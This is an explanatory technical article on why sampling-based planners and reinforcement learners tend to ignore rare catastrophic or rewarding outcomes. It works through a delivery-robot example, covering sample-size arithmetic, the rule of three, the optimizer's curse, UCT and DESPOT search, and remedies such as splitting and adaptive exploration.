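# How sampling-based planning and reinforcement learning come to ignore rare outcomes, and how to correct it

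## How agents learn and plan from samples

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. In planning, an agent works out a good action in advance, using a model of what each action would lead to. Engineers use both to control robots and vehicles and to play games such as Go, and they use reinforcement learning to train language models that write code and browse the web.

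In nearly all systems that learn or plan from samples, the agent judges an action by trying or simulating it a limited number of times and averaging the results. This works well for common outcomes. But an outcome that occurs once in ten thousand tries will usually be missing from a sample of a few hundred, and the average will then be the same as if the outcome were impossible. The omission would go unnoticed in many tasks, but it matters when the missing outcome has a very large effect. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) gives the examples of an agent that deletes a production database or makes an irreversible financial transaction, where a single run does the damage, however unlikely it was.

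### What the agent tries to maximize

A state is the situation the agent is in. For a delivery robot, this might be its position, its battery level and the traffic around it. An action is something the agent can do in that state. After each action, the environment moves to a new state, often partly by chance, and the agent receives a reward, a number its designers use to express how well things are going. A policy is the rule, often a neural network, that the agent uses to choose an action in each state.

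Rewards arrive one after another, so the agent needs a way to add them up. The return is the total reward that follows from a state or action, usually with later rewards counting for less. Kevin Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes it as

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86.

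Because chance plays a part, the same action can lead to very different returns. The standard answer in decision theory is to maximize expected utility: multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the products, and choose the action with the highest sum. In symbols,

EU = Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome xᵢ and u(xᵢ) is how good that outcome is. In reinforcement learning the return plays the part of utility, and the value of a state under a policy is the expected return from there. Under this formula a rare outcome counts in proportion to its probability, with no cut-off at the bottom. A one-in-10,000 chance of losing 50,000 weighs exactly as much as a sure loss of 5.

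An exact expectation is hard to compute because it covers every possible future. According to Murphy's textbook, searching d steps ahead takes (number of states × number of actions)^d steps of work. A toy problem with 1,000 states and five actions needs about 10³⁷ steps to look ten moves ahead, and real problems are much larger. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). Planning is harder still when the agent cannot observe the state directly, as a car cannot observe where a pedestrian means to walk. *DESPOT* (Ye, Somani and colleagues, 2016) describes two "curses" in this setting. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with how far ahead the agent looks. Often the agent also does not know the probabilities, so no amount of computation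 would give it the exact expectation.

Agents therefore learn and plan from samples. A rollout is one simulated or real run of the future under a policy, from a starting state to an end point. A Monte Carlo estimate replaces the exact expected value with the average over many randomly drawn samples, such as the returns of many rollouts. If the planner in the toy problem draws three possible next states for each action, its work falls from about 10³⁷ steps to about 6 × 10¹¹ and no longer depends on the number of states. This reduction comes entirely from ignoring the other 997 possible next states.

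### Where samples take the place of the expectation

Some agents sample each time they make a decision. They run a batch of rollouts from the current state, take the action with the best average result, and repeat the process at the next step. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind published in 2017, ran 1,600 simulations for each move. Ye and colleagues ran their planner on a self-driving golf cart that drove among pedestrians in real time. The planner draws a fixed number of random scenarios, each of which fixes the outcome of every chance event in advance, and searches for the policy that does best across them. As few as 500 scenarios were enough for good results on some very large test problems. But the search tree contains only the observations that occur in the sampled scenarios, so if no scenario includes a child running out from behind a parked van, the tree has no branch for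 that event.

Other agents sample during training, by learning from their own past attempts in the real world or a simulator. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the simplest version. Each time the robot passes through a state, it moves its value estimate for that state toward the return it went on to receive, so the estimate is a running average of those returns. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008) consider a robot on rugged terrain that a sudden gust of wind can roll over. They warn that if gusts occur at their natural rate, the robot may meet too few of them to learn an accurate value. Any resulting error is already in the policy when the robot starts work after training.

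A third group simulates inside a model that the agent has itself learned. Trial and error is slow; Murphy's textbook mentions a robot hand that needed 100 years of simulated practice to learn to handle a Rubik's cube. One remedy is to fit a world model, a learned model that predicts what happens next, to a modest amount of real data and then draw rollouts from it. For example, a home heating controller might learn how a house behaves over two mild winters and then practise on thousands of simulated ones. All the simulated winters are based on the two real ones, neither of which included a week-long power cut in deep frost. The agent is limited by the real data used to fit the model, and running the model for longer does not add to that data.

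### Implicit probability discounting and the shortcut example

Implicit probability discounting means behaving as if outcomes below some probability had probability zero, as a side effect of how the agent computes and not by an adopted rule. The mechanism fits in one line. If a rare event has probability p, the expected return splits into two parts:

E[G] = (1 − p) · E[G | no event] + p · E[G | event]

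If the event never occurs in the samples, their average estimates only E[G | no event] and leaves out the event's contribution to the expected return, however large it is.

An outcome is rare when its probability per trial is small compared with 1/N, where N is the number of independent samples used for one estimate or decision. An outcome with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is rare for a planner that samples 500 scenarios but common for a simulator that runs ten million. Rarity alone does no harm, and Frank and colleagues' definition of rare events also requires them to have a large effect on the value of the policy.

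A delivery robot will serve as the running example. It can take its usual route, which counts as zero, or a shortcut that gains 1 unit per trip, say in time saved. With probability 1 in 10,000 a trip by the shortcut ends in a loss of 50,000: the robot is wrecked, or someone is hurt. The shortcut is therefore worth

0.9999 × 1 − 0.0001 × 50,000 = 0.9999 − 5 ≈ −4

per trip. An agent that maximizes expected utility refuses it. A robot that has only ever seen uneventful trips puts the shortcut at +1 and takes it every time. And most robots will see only uneventful trips: after 1,000 tries, about nine in ten still have a clean record.

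In January 2026 a train in Miami destroyed a delivery robot that had stopped on the tracks, injuring no one, according to the OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robot Destroyed by Train After Malfunction in Miami* (2026). The robot's operator, Coco Robotics, blamed a "rare hardware failure", so this was not a planning error. But Futurism's *On the Rails* also quotes the company as saying that it had worked in Miami for over a year and crossed those same tracks several times a day without a major incident. A learner that averaged the outcomes from that year would have estimated the risk of a major incident at the crossing as zero.

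More careful record-keeping would not have helped the agent, because a record with no failures looks the same whether the danger is absent or merely rare. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) calls this the "empty-tail artifact" and reports a case from its own experiments. The researchers had set tools to fail at random at various rates, but no failures occurred in any of the 90 test cells at the three lowest rates. The result looked on the summary graph just like the sharp change in model behaviour that they had predicted. Only a count of the failures showed that the models had had nothing to react to.

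### What it is not

The word "discounting" can be confused with the discount factor γ, which shrinks later rewards regardless of how likely they are. The shortcut's loss occurs on the same trip as its gain, so γ has little effect on the comparison.

The number of rollouts sets an implicit threshold below which the robot tends to ignore risks, though nobody chose that threshold as a policy. A designer could instead openly decide that the robot should disregard any danger below one in 1,000, and people could then debate whether that is wise. Unlike that fixed threshold, the implicit one changes with the computing budget. Given a hundred times as many rollouts, the robot may stop taking a shortcut it took yesterday, even though nobody has changed its goals. An engineer who picks a sample size for speed is therefore also setting how rare a danger must be for the robot to ignore it, probably without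 knowing it.

Implicit discounting is harder to distinguish from false belief. Suppose the engineers have written the correct one-in-10,000 chance into the simulator, and the robot draws 500 rollouts from it before each trip. The model is correct, but the robot will still take the shortcut about 95 times in 100. More samples, or better-chosen ones, would help, but better information about the risk would not. A robot whose model puts the chance at one in 100,000 has a false belief instead. It would take the shortcut even with a perfect calculation, since the break-even point is about one in 50,000, so it needs a more accurate estimate. The distinction is less clear with learned world models, because the model may be wrong about an event precisely because the event never appeared in its training data. It still makes sense to count this as implicit discounting, since the error comes from a finite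 sample and nobody chose it.

Risk aversion is a separate issue. *Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary tree search stores only an average return for each action, so it cannot distinguish a certain 5 from a coin flip between 10 and 0. The paper's planner keeps the whole distribution of returns and can favour the safer option. This is useful for someone who dislikes risk, but the delivery robot can refuse the shortcut without being risk-averse, because the shortcut's average return is already −4. Giving extra weight to the worst samples also doesn't help if none of them includes the disaster.

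Psychologists have found that people also tend to underweight rare events when they learn from experience. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students choices between pairs of gambles. Half of them read the odds. The others clicked a button to sample outcomes from each gamble as often as they liked, and the median student stopped after 15 draws across the two gambles. In one problem, students chose between a sure loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Among those who had read the odds, 64% took the sure loss, compared with 28% of those who had sampled. Small samples may not fully explain this difference, since the researchers also considered a tendency to overweight recent draws. These "rare" events were also far more common than a one-in-10,000 accident. Still,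 *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) lists the underweighting of rare events among the most robust findings about how people decide from experience.

### Rare gains disappear too

Sampling can also hide rare gains. Suppose a detour loses 1 unit of reward per trip but brings in 50,000 once in 10,000 trips. It is worth about +4 per trip, but a robot that has never seen the payoff will avoid it. Hertwig and colleagues also found this effect with rare gains when they offered students a choice between a sure 3 and a 10% chance of 32. Of the 25 students who learned about the gamble by sampling, 18 never saw the 32, and only 20% of the 25 chose the gamble, compared with 48% of those who had read the odds.

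*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) shows that reinforcement learning can fail to teach a model the right move when the model has rarely seen it. The researchers built small language models that played a puzzle game in which a familiar tool sometimes stops working for good and the right move is to switch to another. They wrote all the games from which the models first learned, so they controlled how often a model had seen the switch. They then applied reinforcement learning, which rewarded the models for solving the puzzle. When the switch appeared in one in 232 of the relevant decisions or fewer, none of 90 training runs learned it, and training reduced the small probability that the models had given to the right move by between a quarter and a half. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs at the one-in-232 level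 learned to switch, so the original amount of training had been too small.

When an agent ignores a rare loss, the mistake tends to come to light as an accident, but when it ignores a rare gain, the mistake may never come to light. This difference matters for anyone testing an agent. A robot that wrongly takes the shortcut keeps collecting evidence about it and sooner or later suffers the full loss, but one that wrongly avoids the detour collects no further evidence about it. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* explains that, more generally, an agent that always picks the same action in a given state observes rewards only for that action, so its designers have to make it explore.

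Someone building such an agent, or deciding whether to trust it, can start by finding where in the computation the rare outcome is lost, then identify the decision rule the agent in effect follows as a result. The next steps are to measure how likely the rare failure is, correct the planning or training to account for it, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

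## Working out which outcomes a given number of samples will miss

If an outcome has probability p on each trial, one trial misses it with probability 1 − p, and N independent trials all miss it with probability

P(no sighting) = (1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−Np)

The approximation is close when p is small, so the chance of missing the outcome depends almost entirely on Np, the expected number of sightings. The samples miss the outcome 37% of the time when Np is 1 and 5% of the time when Np is 3. An engineer who wants a 95% chance of seeing an outcome at least once therefore needs about 3/p samples. The delivery robot's shortcut has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a loss, so it would take about 30,000 trips.

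The formula assumes that the trials are independent. If ice causes the accidents, a thousand trips on the same dry afternoon are much less likely to include an accident than a thousand trips spread over a year.

### The rule of three

The same formula also works in reverse, for someone who has seen no failures and wants to know how high the risk could still be. Setting (1 − p)^N equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

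p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Any higher risk would have produced at least one failure with a probability above 95%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications in their keyhole operations, provided that they had more than 30 patients. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* applies it to 100 patients who came to no harm under a new policy. The true risk could still be as high as 3%.

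For the shortcut, the figures are as follows.

| Samples (N) | Chance of seeing no loss | Upper bound on the risk after a clean record | Average per trip with no loss | Average per trip with exactly one loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 1 in 33 | +1 | −499 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 1 in 333 | +1 | −49 |
| 10,000 | 37% | 1 in 3,333 | +1 | −4 |
| 30,000 | 5% | 1 in 10,000 | +1 | −0.7 |

The robot would need roughly 150,000 clean trips before the upper bound fell to the break-even risk of about one in 50,000.

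*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper bound as if it were the probability, though it seems cautious, can lead to bad decisions. Suppose the shortcut has 10,000 clean trips behind it, as it will 37% of the time, and the usual route, which is in fact safe, has only 1,000. If the same loss of 50,000 is conceivable on both, the shortcut's value calculated from the bounds is about −14 and the usual route's is −150. The robot would choose the dangerous shortcut because it has more data on that route. The paper recommends starting from a prior, an initial estimate that uses everything already known about the hazard, and then using the full range of uncertainty that remains after the data. For a delivery robot, accident records from other cities might supply the prior.

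### Why an unbiased average still misleads

A sample average is unbiased, which means that its mean over many repetitions approaches the true value, about −4 for the shortcut. But with 100 samples, the average is +1 in 99% of cases and about −499 in almost all the others. These errors cancel out across many robots, but each robot acts on its own average, so 99 in 100 take the shortcut.

The usual error bar doesn't reveal the problem either, because engineers normally estimate the uncertainty of an average from the spread of the samples. If all 100 trips return +1, the spread is zero and the estimate looks perfectly precise.

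The effect is weaker for less extreme probabilities but does not disappear. In *The Role of Information Sampling in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues imagine 1,000 people who each draw 20 samples from a gamble in which one outcome has a 10% chance. About 285 of them see it twice, the expected number. Another 392 see it once or never, and 323 see it three times or more. Their average estimate is correct, but more of them underestimate the chance than overestimate it.

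To measure a rare probability, rather than just notice the event, takes many more samples. Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015), in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, give the calculation for a robot that estimates its chance of a collision by simulating a planned path many times. The estimate is the share of runs that end in a collision. Its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/N), and dividing by p gives the relative error:

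relative error ≈ 1/√(Np)

With 10,000 samples of the shortcut, the typical error in the estimated probability is as large as the probability itself. Reducing the error to 10% of the probability takes a million samples, and an event ten times rarer would take ten million. Importance sampling, which makes the event more common in the samples and then corrects for the change, can greatly reduce the number of samples needed.

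Making a decision may require less precision than estimating a probability. With 30,000 samples, the robot rejects the shortcut 95% of the time, because a single loss makes the average negative, but its estimate of the probability would still typically be off by more than half.

Rules of thumb about sample size can mislead for the same reason. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) cites a statistics textbook's advice that 100 samples are often enough, but that 2,500 or more may be needed to avoid discounting rare events. With 2,500 samples, the robot would still miss the shortcut's loss 78% of the time.

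### Choosing among many options

So far the robot has had only one shortcut to consider, but real planners compare many actions and choose the one with the best estimate, which makes the problem worse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the chosen option is on average worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. An option can get the highest estimate because it is good or because its error was favourable, and choosing the highest estimate selects for both.

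Suppose three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85, so a decision maker who picks that option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. With 30 such options, the expected disappointment is about 2. It shrinks when the options' true values differ. According to corrected figures that Smith and Winkler published in 2007, it falls to 0.54 when the three true values are one standard deviation apart and to 0.07 when they are three standard deviations apart.

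The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses that the curse is an overoptimistic estimate of value, which need not lead to a bad decision. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* gives an example where it can. An agent can stop and receive zero, or continue to a state with many possible actions, each worth −0.1 on average but with noisy rewards. Some of these actions look profitable by chance, so the agent may continue when it should stop.

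Rare losses make this problem especially bad. The errors are skewed rather than bell-shaped, so an estimate is usually somewhat too high and occasionally far too low. The options with the best averages are therefore the ones whose losses were not drawn. Suppose the robot can choose between its usual route and 20 different shortcuts, each with its own 1-in-10,000 loss, and draws 30,000 samples of each. For any one shortcut, the chance of drawing no losses is only 5%. But the chance that this happens for at least one of the 20 is 64%, and the robot will then take such a shortcut. With 100 shortcuts the chance is about 99%, so a sample size that was adequate for one shortcut is far too small for 100.

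A planner that searches over thousands of candidate actions is in this position at every decision. *SAFER* (2026), which describes a self-driving system that tests candidate actions in a learned world model, notes that the search tends to favor candidates whose value the model overestimates. These are typically candidates the training data does not cover.

One way to remove the bias that comes from selection is to evaluate the chosen option again on new samples, but this does not make the rare loss any easier to see. If the first 1,000 samples of a shortcut contained no loss, a second 1,000 will also contain none 90% of the time. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) surveyed published work on decision policies learned from data and found that very few papers corrected for this bias. It warns that the large improvements they report may come from noisy predictions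 about tail events or rare groups.

### Fresh samples, fixed samples and many runs

A planner that draws new samples at every decision has many chances to sample a hazard. With 100 samples per decision and 1,000 decisions, it draws 100,000 samples, and the chance that none of them contains the shortcut's loss is about one in 22,000.

Sampling the disaster once may not help much, however, if the planner discards its samples after each decision. If each decision is a separate trip, the planner will reject the shortcut on about 10 of the 1,000 trips and take it on the other 990. Even on a single long trip, it may turn back at one step and then reverse that choice at the next, when a new set of samples doesn't include the disaster. A designer could fix this by storing any disaster that turns up in simulation and including it in later decisions.

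A trained policy is different because its samples are fixed once training ends. If the loss never occurred in training, the policy will take the shortcut every time. Suppose a company trains one policy on 1,000 simulated trips and installs it in 1,000 robots. There is a 90% chance that all the robots take the shortcut and a 10% chance that none do. If each robot had instead learned from its own 1,000 simulated trips, about 95 of them would have encountered the loss and would refuse the shortcut. The expected number of robots taking the shortcut is the same in both cases, but the disagreement among separately trained robots would give engineers a reason to investigate. Identical copies would all make the same choice, so comparing them would not reveal the problem.

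Vul and colleagues discuss a similar pattern in people. Someone who bases several judgments on the same few remembered cases will give more similar answers than someone who draws fresh samples for each judgment.

The number of runs after release is usually much larger than the number of samples before it. The chance of at least one failure in M runs is

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^M

For a robot that always takes the shortcut, the chance of at least one accident is 9.5% over 1,000 trips, 63% over 10,000 and 95% over 30,000. If the 1,000 robots make ten trips a day each, they will more likely than not have an accident on the first day, and will average about one a day. The 1,000 training trips without an accident did not rule this out. By the rule of three, N clean runs are compatible with up to 3M/N failures in M further runs, which for this fleet is 30 a day.

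Anyone judging a test result should therefore compare the number of test runs with the number of runs planned after release. If far more runs are planned than were tested, many could fail even though no test run did.

### How people choose from samples

The experiment with 100 students showed that small samples can mislead people too. The later chapter by Hertwig and colleagues reports what the 50 students who sampled the gambles had seen. Across the six problems, 44% of the sampling sequences did not include the rare outcome. In the two problems where the rare outcome was the bad one, all 21 students who had not seen it chose the gamble, compared with 19 of the 29 who had.

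Most of the students seem to have made sensible use of misleading data. They chose the option with the better average in their own samples 74% of the time, but the option that was actually better only 44% of the time. They also gave more weight to recent draws, which effectively made their small samples even smaller. The second half of a student's draws predicted the choice correctly in 75% of cases, compared with 59% for the first half.

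A much larger review, *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, supports the main finding. It combined 80 data sets in which 4,400 people made 45,239 choices from experience. When people could decide when to stop, they took a median of 20 draws and missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of cases. Compared with people who had read the odds, they chose as if rare events mattered less. The difference was 9.7 percentage points on one measure and 13.4 on another. It rose to about 20 points when one option was safe, and in those problems it was larger for rarer outcomes. When both options were risky, it almost disappeared on the first measure.

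Small samples were the largest cause of the gap, but the gap remained when people's samples closely matched the true probabilities. Klingebiel and Zhu attribute part of it to statistical confidence, since a small sample gives people less reason to be sure which option is better.

*Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events* (Szollosi, Liang and colleagues, 2019) reports a further difference between people and sampling algorithms. In the first experiment, participants chose 120 times between a sure loss of 3 and a 15% chance of losing 20. The two options were equal on average, and participants saw the results of both after every choice. They chose the gamble more often than the sure loss, yet when asked, they put the chance of the large loss above 15%. The paper attributes this to many participants believing they could predict when the loss was coming and avoid it. A program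 that only averages its samples does not look for such patterns. The human experiments show that small samples can distort choices, but they are therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect in a machine.

People may also have some protection that a simple averaging program lacks. In *Rationalizing subjective probability distortions*, Srivastava and Vul consider someone deciding whether to pay $5 to insure against a 1% chance of losing $1,000. If that person recalled 20 past experiences at random, about 80% of the time none would include the loss, and the person would turn down a good deal. Srivastava and Vul argue that people avoid this mistake because surprising events are easier to remember. In one of their experiments, 30 students played a game with pictures of flags, and an hour later they recognized every flag that had broken the game's usual pattern.

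### When a few samples are enough

Drawing few samples can still be a good strategy. Vul and colleagues make the best-known argument for it in *One and Done?* They consider a choice between two actions, exactly one of which will turn out to be correct. The better action is correct with probability p. An agent draws k samples of how things might turn out and takes the action that was correct in most of them. If q is the chance that this majority favours the better action, the agent is right with probability

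qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

Suppose p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1. An agent that knew which action was better would be right 75% of the time, and one that guessed would be right 50% of the time. An agent that draws one sample is right 67% of the time. Further samples improve accuracy by less and less, and each one takes time that the agent could spend on its next decision. If a correct choice earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, and acting takes less than ten times as long as drawing a sample, the best number of samples is one.

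This argument is sound for many everyday choices, such as picking between a bridge and a tunnel on the way to the airport, but it assumes that all correct choices are equally good and all mistakes are equally bad. Under that assumption the shortcut looks excellent, because it is the correct choice on 9,999 trips out of 10,000. Yet a robot that always took it would lose 4 units per trip on average. Taking more samples would not change this if the robot only counted how often each action did better.

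Vul and colleagues recognize this limit and illustrate it with Russian roulette. Pulling the trigger does no harm five times out of six, so an agent that draws three samples has a 58% chance of never considering the bullet. They suggest that an agent could sample high-stakes situations more often than they occur. Across 25 earlier experiments, they also found that participants behaved as if they drew more samples when a better decision was worth more money (a correlation of 0.61).

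The size of the worst loss therefore determines whether a small sample is safe to use. If the penalty for an accident on the shortcut were 5,000 instead of 50,000, the shortcut would be worth about +0.5 per trip. A robot that had never seen an accident would overestimate the shortcut's value but would still be right to take it.

An engineer can make a rough check by multiplying the rule-of-three bound, 3/N, by the worst plausible loss and comparing the result with the gain. After 1,000 clean trips, a gain of 1 per trip justifies the shortcut only if the worst loss is below about 333. The check can reject safe options, so failing it is a reason to look for better evidence about the hazard. It also needs an upper limit on the loss, which some problems do not have. In the St. Petersburg gamble, for example, payoffs grow without limit as they become less likely.

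## Checking what a search tree leaves out

A planner that searches several steps ahead usually runs most of its simulations on the options that look best so far, so any one branch can get far fewer samples than the total. To work out which outcomes the search will miss, an engineer needs to know how many simulations each branch gets.

### How Monte Carlo tree search works

Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree in which each node is a state and each link is an action. Kim, Gur and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Heuristics for Planning with Rare Catastrophic Events*, describe four steps that the program repeats for every simulation:

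1. Selection: starting from the current state, the program moves down the tree, choosing an action at each node, until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. Expansion: it adds one new node there.
3. Evaluation: it simulates what happens next from the new node under a simple default policy, such as random moves.
4. Backup: it passes the result back up the path and updates the average at every node along the way.

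A common rule for the selection step is UCB1, short for "upper confidence bound", and researchers call the combination UCT. At each node, UCB1 picks the action i with the highest value of

X̄ᵢ + c √(ln n / nᵢ)

where X̄ᵢ is the action's average result so far, nᵢ is the number of times the program has tried it, and n is the number of tries of all the actions together. The second term is a bonus for neglected actions. Its size depends on the exploration constant c, which engineers have to match to the range of possible rewards.

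Suppose the delivery robot uses UCB1 with 10,000 simulations to choose between its usual route and the shortcut. With c = 1.4, the usual route gets only about 17 simulations as long as the shortcut keeps returning +1. The shortcut gets the rest, so the search has a 63% chance of sampling the loss. If the engineers scale c to the full range of rewards, which makes c about 70,000, the simulations split almost evenly and the chance drops to 39%.

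The small constant causes a different problem once a loss has occurred. Suppose the penalty for an accident is 5,000 instead of 50,000, so that the shortcut is worth taking. If the 100th simulation of the shortcut includes an accident, the average falls to −49. The bonus is far too small to make the search try the shortcut again, so the robot rejects a good route.

### How DESPOT works

DESPOT, the planner that Ye and colleagues ran on their golf cart, draws K scenarios in advance. Each is a starting state and a list of random numbers between 0 and 1, one for each future step. On the shortcut, for example, a number below 0.0001 could mean an accident. Any sequence of actions then has exactly one result in each scenario.

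A DESPOT tree is much smaller than a full search tree. With five actions, ten possible observations per step and a depth of five, a full tree has roughly 300 million nodes, while a DESPOT tree with 500 scenarios has at most about 1.6 million.

However, scenarios that produce different observations go to different branches, so the deeper nodes hold few scenarios. With five equally likely observations at each step, a node three steps down holds about four of the 500 scenarios. A hazard there with a 10% chance of striking would be missing from about two-thirds of such nodes, where the planner would treat the risky action as safe. Ye and colleagues call this overfitting. To limit it, DESPOT subtracts a penalty for each node in a plan and falls back on a default policy where too few scenarios remain. The fallback protects the robot only if the default policy is safe.

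The plan also falls back on the default policy if the robot observes something that no scenario contained. In practice the robot makes a new plan after every step, so if a child runs out from behind a van, the next plan will include the child. But the cart will already have approached the van at a speed chosen by a plan that didn't include the child.

### Where a rare outcome drops out

The simplest way for either planner to miss a rare outcome is never to sample it, so the number of simulations that reach the hazard matters. If a line of play receives 2% of 10,000 simulations, only 200 samples can reveal a danger at the end of it.

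A depth limit can exclude an outcome from the tree, however likely it is. Suppose the robot turns into the shortcut now and reaches an icy bridge 25 steps later. If the tree is only 20 steps deep, the planner will count the danger only if the default policy happens to drive onto the bridge or a learned value estimate includes that danger. The loss can still be large after discounting. With γ = 0.95, a loss of 50,000 after 25 steps counts for about 14,000.

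A learned prior can also keep the search away from a branch. AlphaGo-style planners use a neural network to predict which moves are worth considering, and multiply each move's exploration bonus by its predicted probability. If the network gives a move a probability of one in 10,000, the move's bonus after 1,600 simulations is only 0.004 times the exploration constant, on a scale where a win is 1 and a loss is −1. The search will probably never try the move unless the alternatives look very bad.

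Averaging is also a problem when the designers want to limit the worst outcomes as well as maximize expected utility, since an average does not show the worst outcomes, and when the outcome depends on an opponent. It is not a problem for an agent that only maximizes expected utility against chance events, because the average is what that agent needs.

### Why "near-optimal" guarantees do not help

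Ye and colleagues prove that, with high probability, DESPOT finds a plan almost as good as any plan that is small enough to represent compactly. The allowed shortfall is proportional to

R_max / (1 − γ)

where R_max is the largest possible reward. It shrinks as the number of scenarios grows, mostly in proportion to 1/√K, apart from a part that depends on the depth limit.

The proof assumes that no reward is negative, so a designer has to add a constant to every reward. For the delivery robot, adding 50,000 makes an accident worth 0 and an uneventful shortcut trip worth 50,001, which turns the large penalty into a large R_max.

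For a single trip with 500 scenarios and 95% confidence, even the most favourable version of the bound allows a plan that is about 18,000 units worse than the best one. Always taking the shortcut is only 4 units worse than the best plan on average, so a robot that did this would satisfy the bound. Reducing the allowed shortfall to below 4 units would require about 13 billion scenarios.

The bound is very conservative, since about 30,000 scenarios would be enough for the robot to refuse the shortcut 95% of the time. An empty guarantee therefore does not prove that the planner will fail, but it is no evidence of safety either. UCT is guaranteed to find the best action eventually, but Ye and colleagues describe its worst-case running time as "extremely poor".

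### One exploration constant for calm and hazardous settings

Kim and colleagues tested how well UCB1 performs when catastrophes can occur. Their simplest problem was a two-armed bandit, in which a player chooses repeatedly between two options with unknown payoffs. The first option cost about 30 per play and the second about 70. In the calm version, these were the only costs. In the hazardous version, each play of either option also had a 10% chance of costing 1,000 instead. The first option was better in both versions.

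UCB1 worked well with a constant of 50 in the calm version and 400 in the hazardous one, but neither value worked well in both. In the hazardous version, UCB1 with a constant of 50 chose the better option only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice.

In the hazardous version, the options have average costs of 127 and 163, a difference of 36, but single plays have a standard deviation of almost 300. Over 10,000 plays, UCB1 with a constant of 50 tries the option that looks worse only about 16 times. The average of 16 tries is typically off by about 70, so a few unlucky early results can make UCB1 abandon the better option. A constant of 400 gives the other option about 600 tries, which reduces the typical error to about 12. In the calm version, the average costs are 30 and 70, so a handful of tries is enough to tell the options apart, and hundreds more tries of the worse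 one would each add about 40 in unnecessary cost.

An event with a 10% chance is not rare for a player with 10,000 plays, so the experiment shows how a search can mishandle a catastrophe it has sampled, which is a different problem from never sampling one.

Kim and colleagues proposed three remedies. The first, adaptive UCB, treats the two constants as competing rules and plays more often whichever has produced higher rewards. The second is a form of Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible value for each option from the current uncertainty and plays the option with the highest draw. Their version estimates ordinary and catastrophic results separately, along with how often each occurs. It needs no exploration constant, but the designers have to supply a rough estimate of the catastrophe's size. The third is splitting, which copies simulations that come close to the catastrophe so that more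 of them reach it.

The first two remedies, adaptive UCB and modified Thompson sampling, were tested on bandits with many different costs and catastrophe probabilities. Adaptive UCB beat both UCB1 and ordinary Thompson sampling in 73% of these settings, and modified Thompson sampling did so in 78%. When only one option could produce a catastrophe, UCB1 with a small constant was often slightly better than either remedy.

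In the next test, a rover crossed a minefield of 35 grid cells without knowing where the mines were. About 10% of the cells held a mine, which had up to a 10% chance of exploding on each visit. An explosion added a penalty of 10,000, while an ordinary move added between 10 and 110 on average. UCT with a constant of 100 stayed far from the best route even with the largest budgets. The other methods all came close to it eventually, and the two remedies did best when simulations were limited.

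In the last test, one of five unmanned aircraft lost its GPS signal and had to find a new path. It received a reward of 100 for each waypoint it passed and a penalty of 10,000 if it came too close to another aircraft. Kim and colleagues ran 100 random scenarios and also measured how much splitting improved each method.

| Search rule | Return compared with the average of all six rules | Improvement from splitting |
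|---|---|---|
| UCB1, constant 100 | −72% | 7% |
| UCB1, constant 10,000 | +17% | 8% |
| UCB1, constant tuned by an optimizer | +18% | not reported |
| Ordinary Thompson sampling | −15% | 2% |
| Adaptive UCB | +24% | 16% |
| Modified Thompson sampling | +28% | 12% |

To split a simulation, the planner made two copies of it when the aircraft came within 500 feet of another, and two more at 200 feet. It averaged the copies' results before passing them up the tree, so the extra simulations did not make collisions look more common than they were. Splitting changed the computing time by less than 10%. The method depends on choosing the two distances well. It also needs a hazard that approaches gradually, because a sudden hardware failure produces no near misses to copy.

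The modified Thompson sampling offers only brief protection against a loss it has never sampled. It initially gives the catastrophe the weight of one-hundredth of an observation. If the delivery robot used the same weight and a catastrophe size of 50,000, the average penalty for the shortcut would fall below the gain of 1 after about 500 uneventful simulations.

### When the danger is an opponent's reply

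A strong opponent looks for the most damaging reply and plays it, however rarely other players would find it. A search that leaves out this reply misses a critical line of play. Weighting that line by a small probability would be a mistake, because the opponent's reply is not a chance event.

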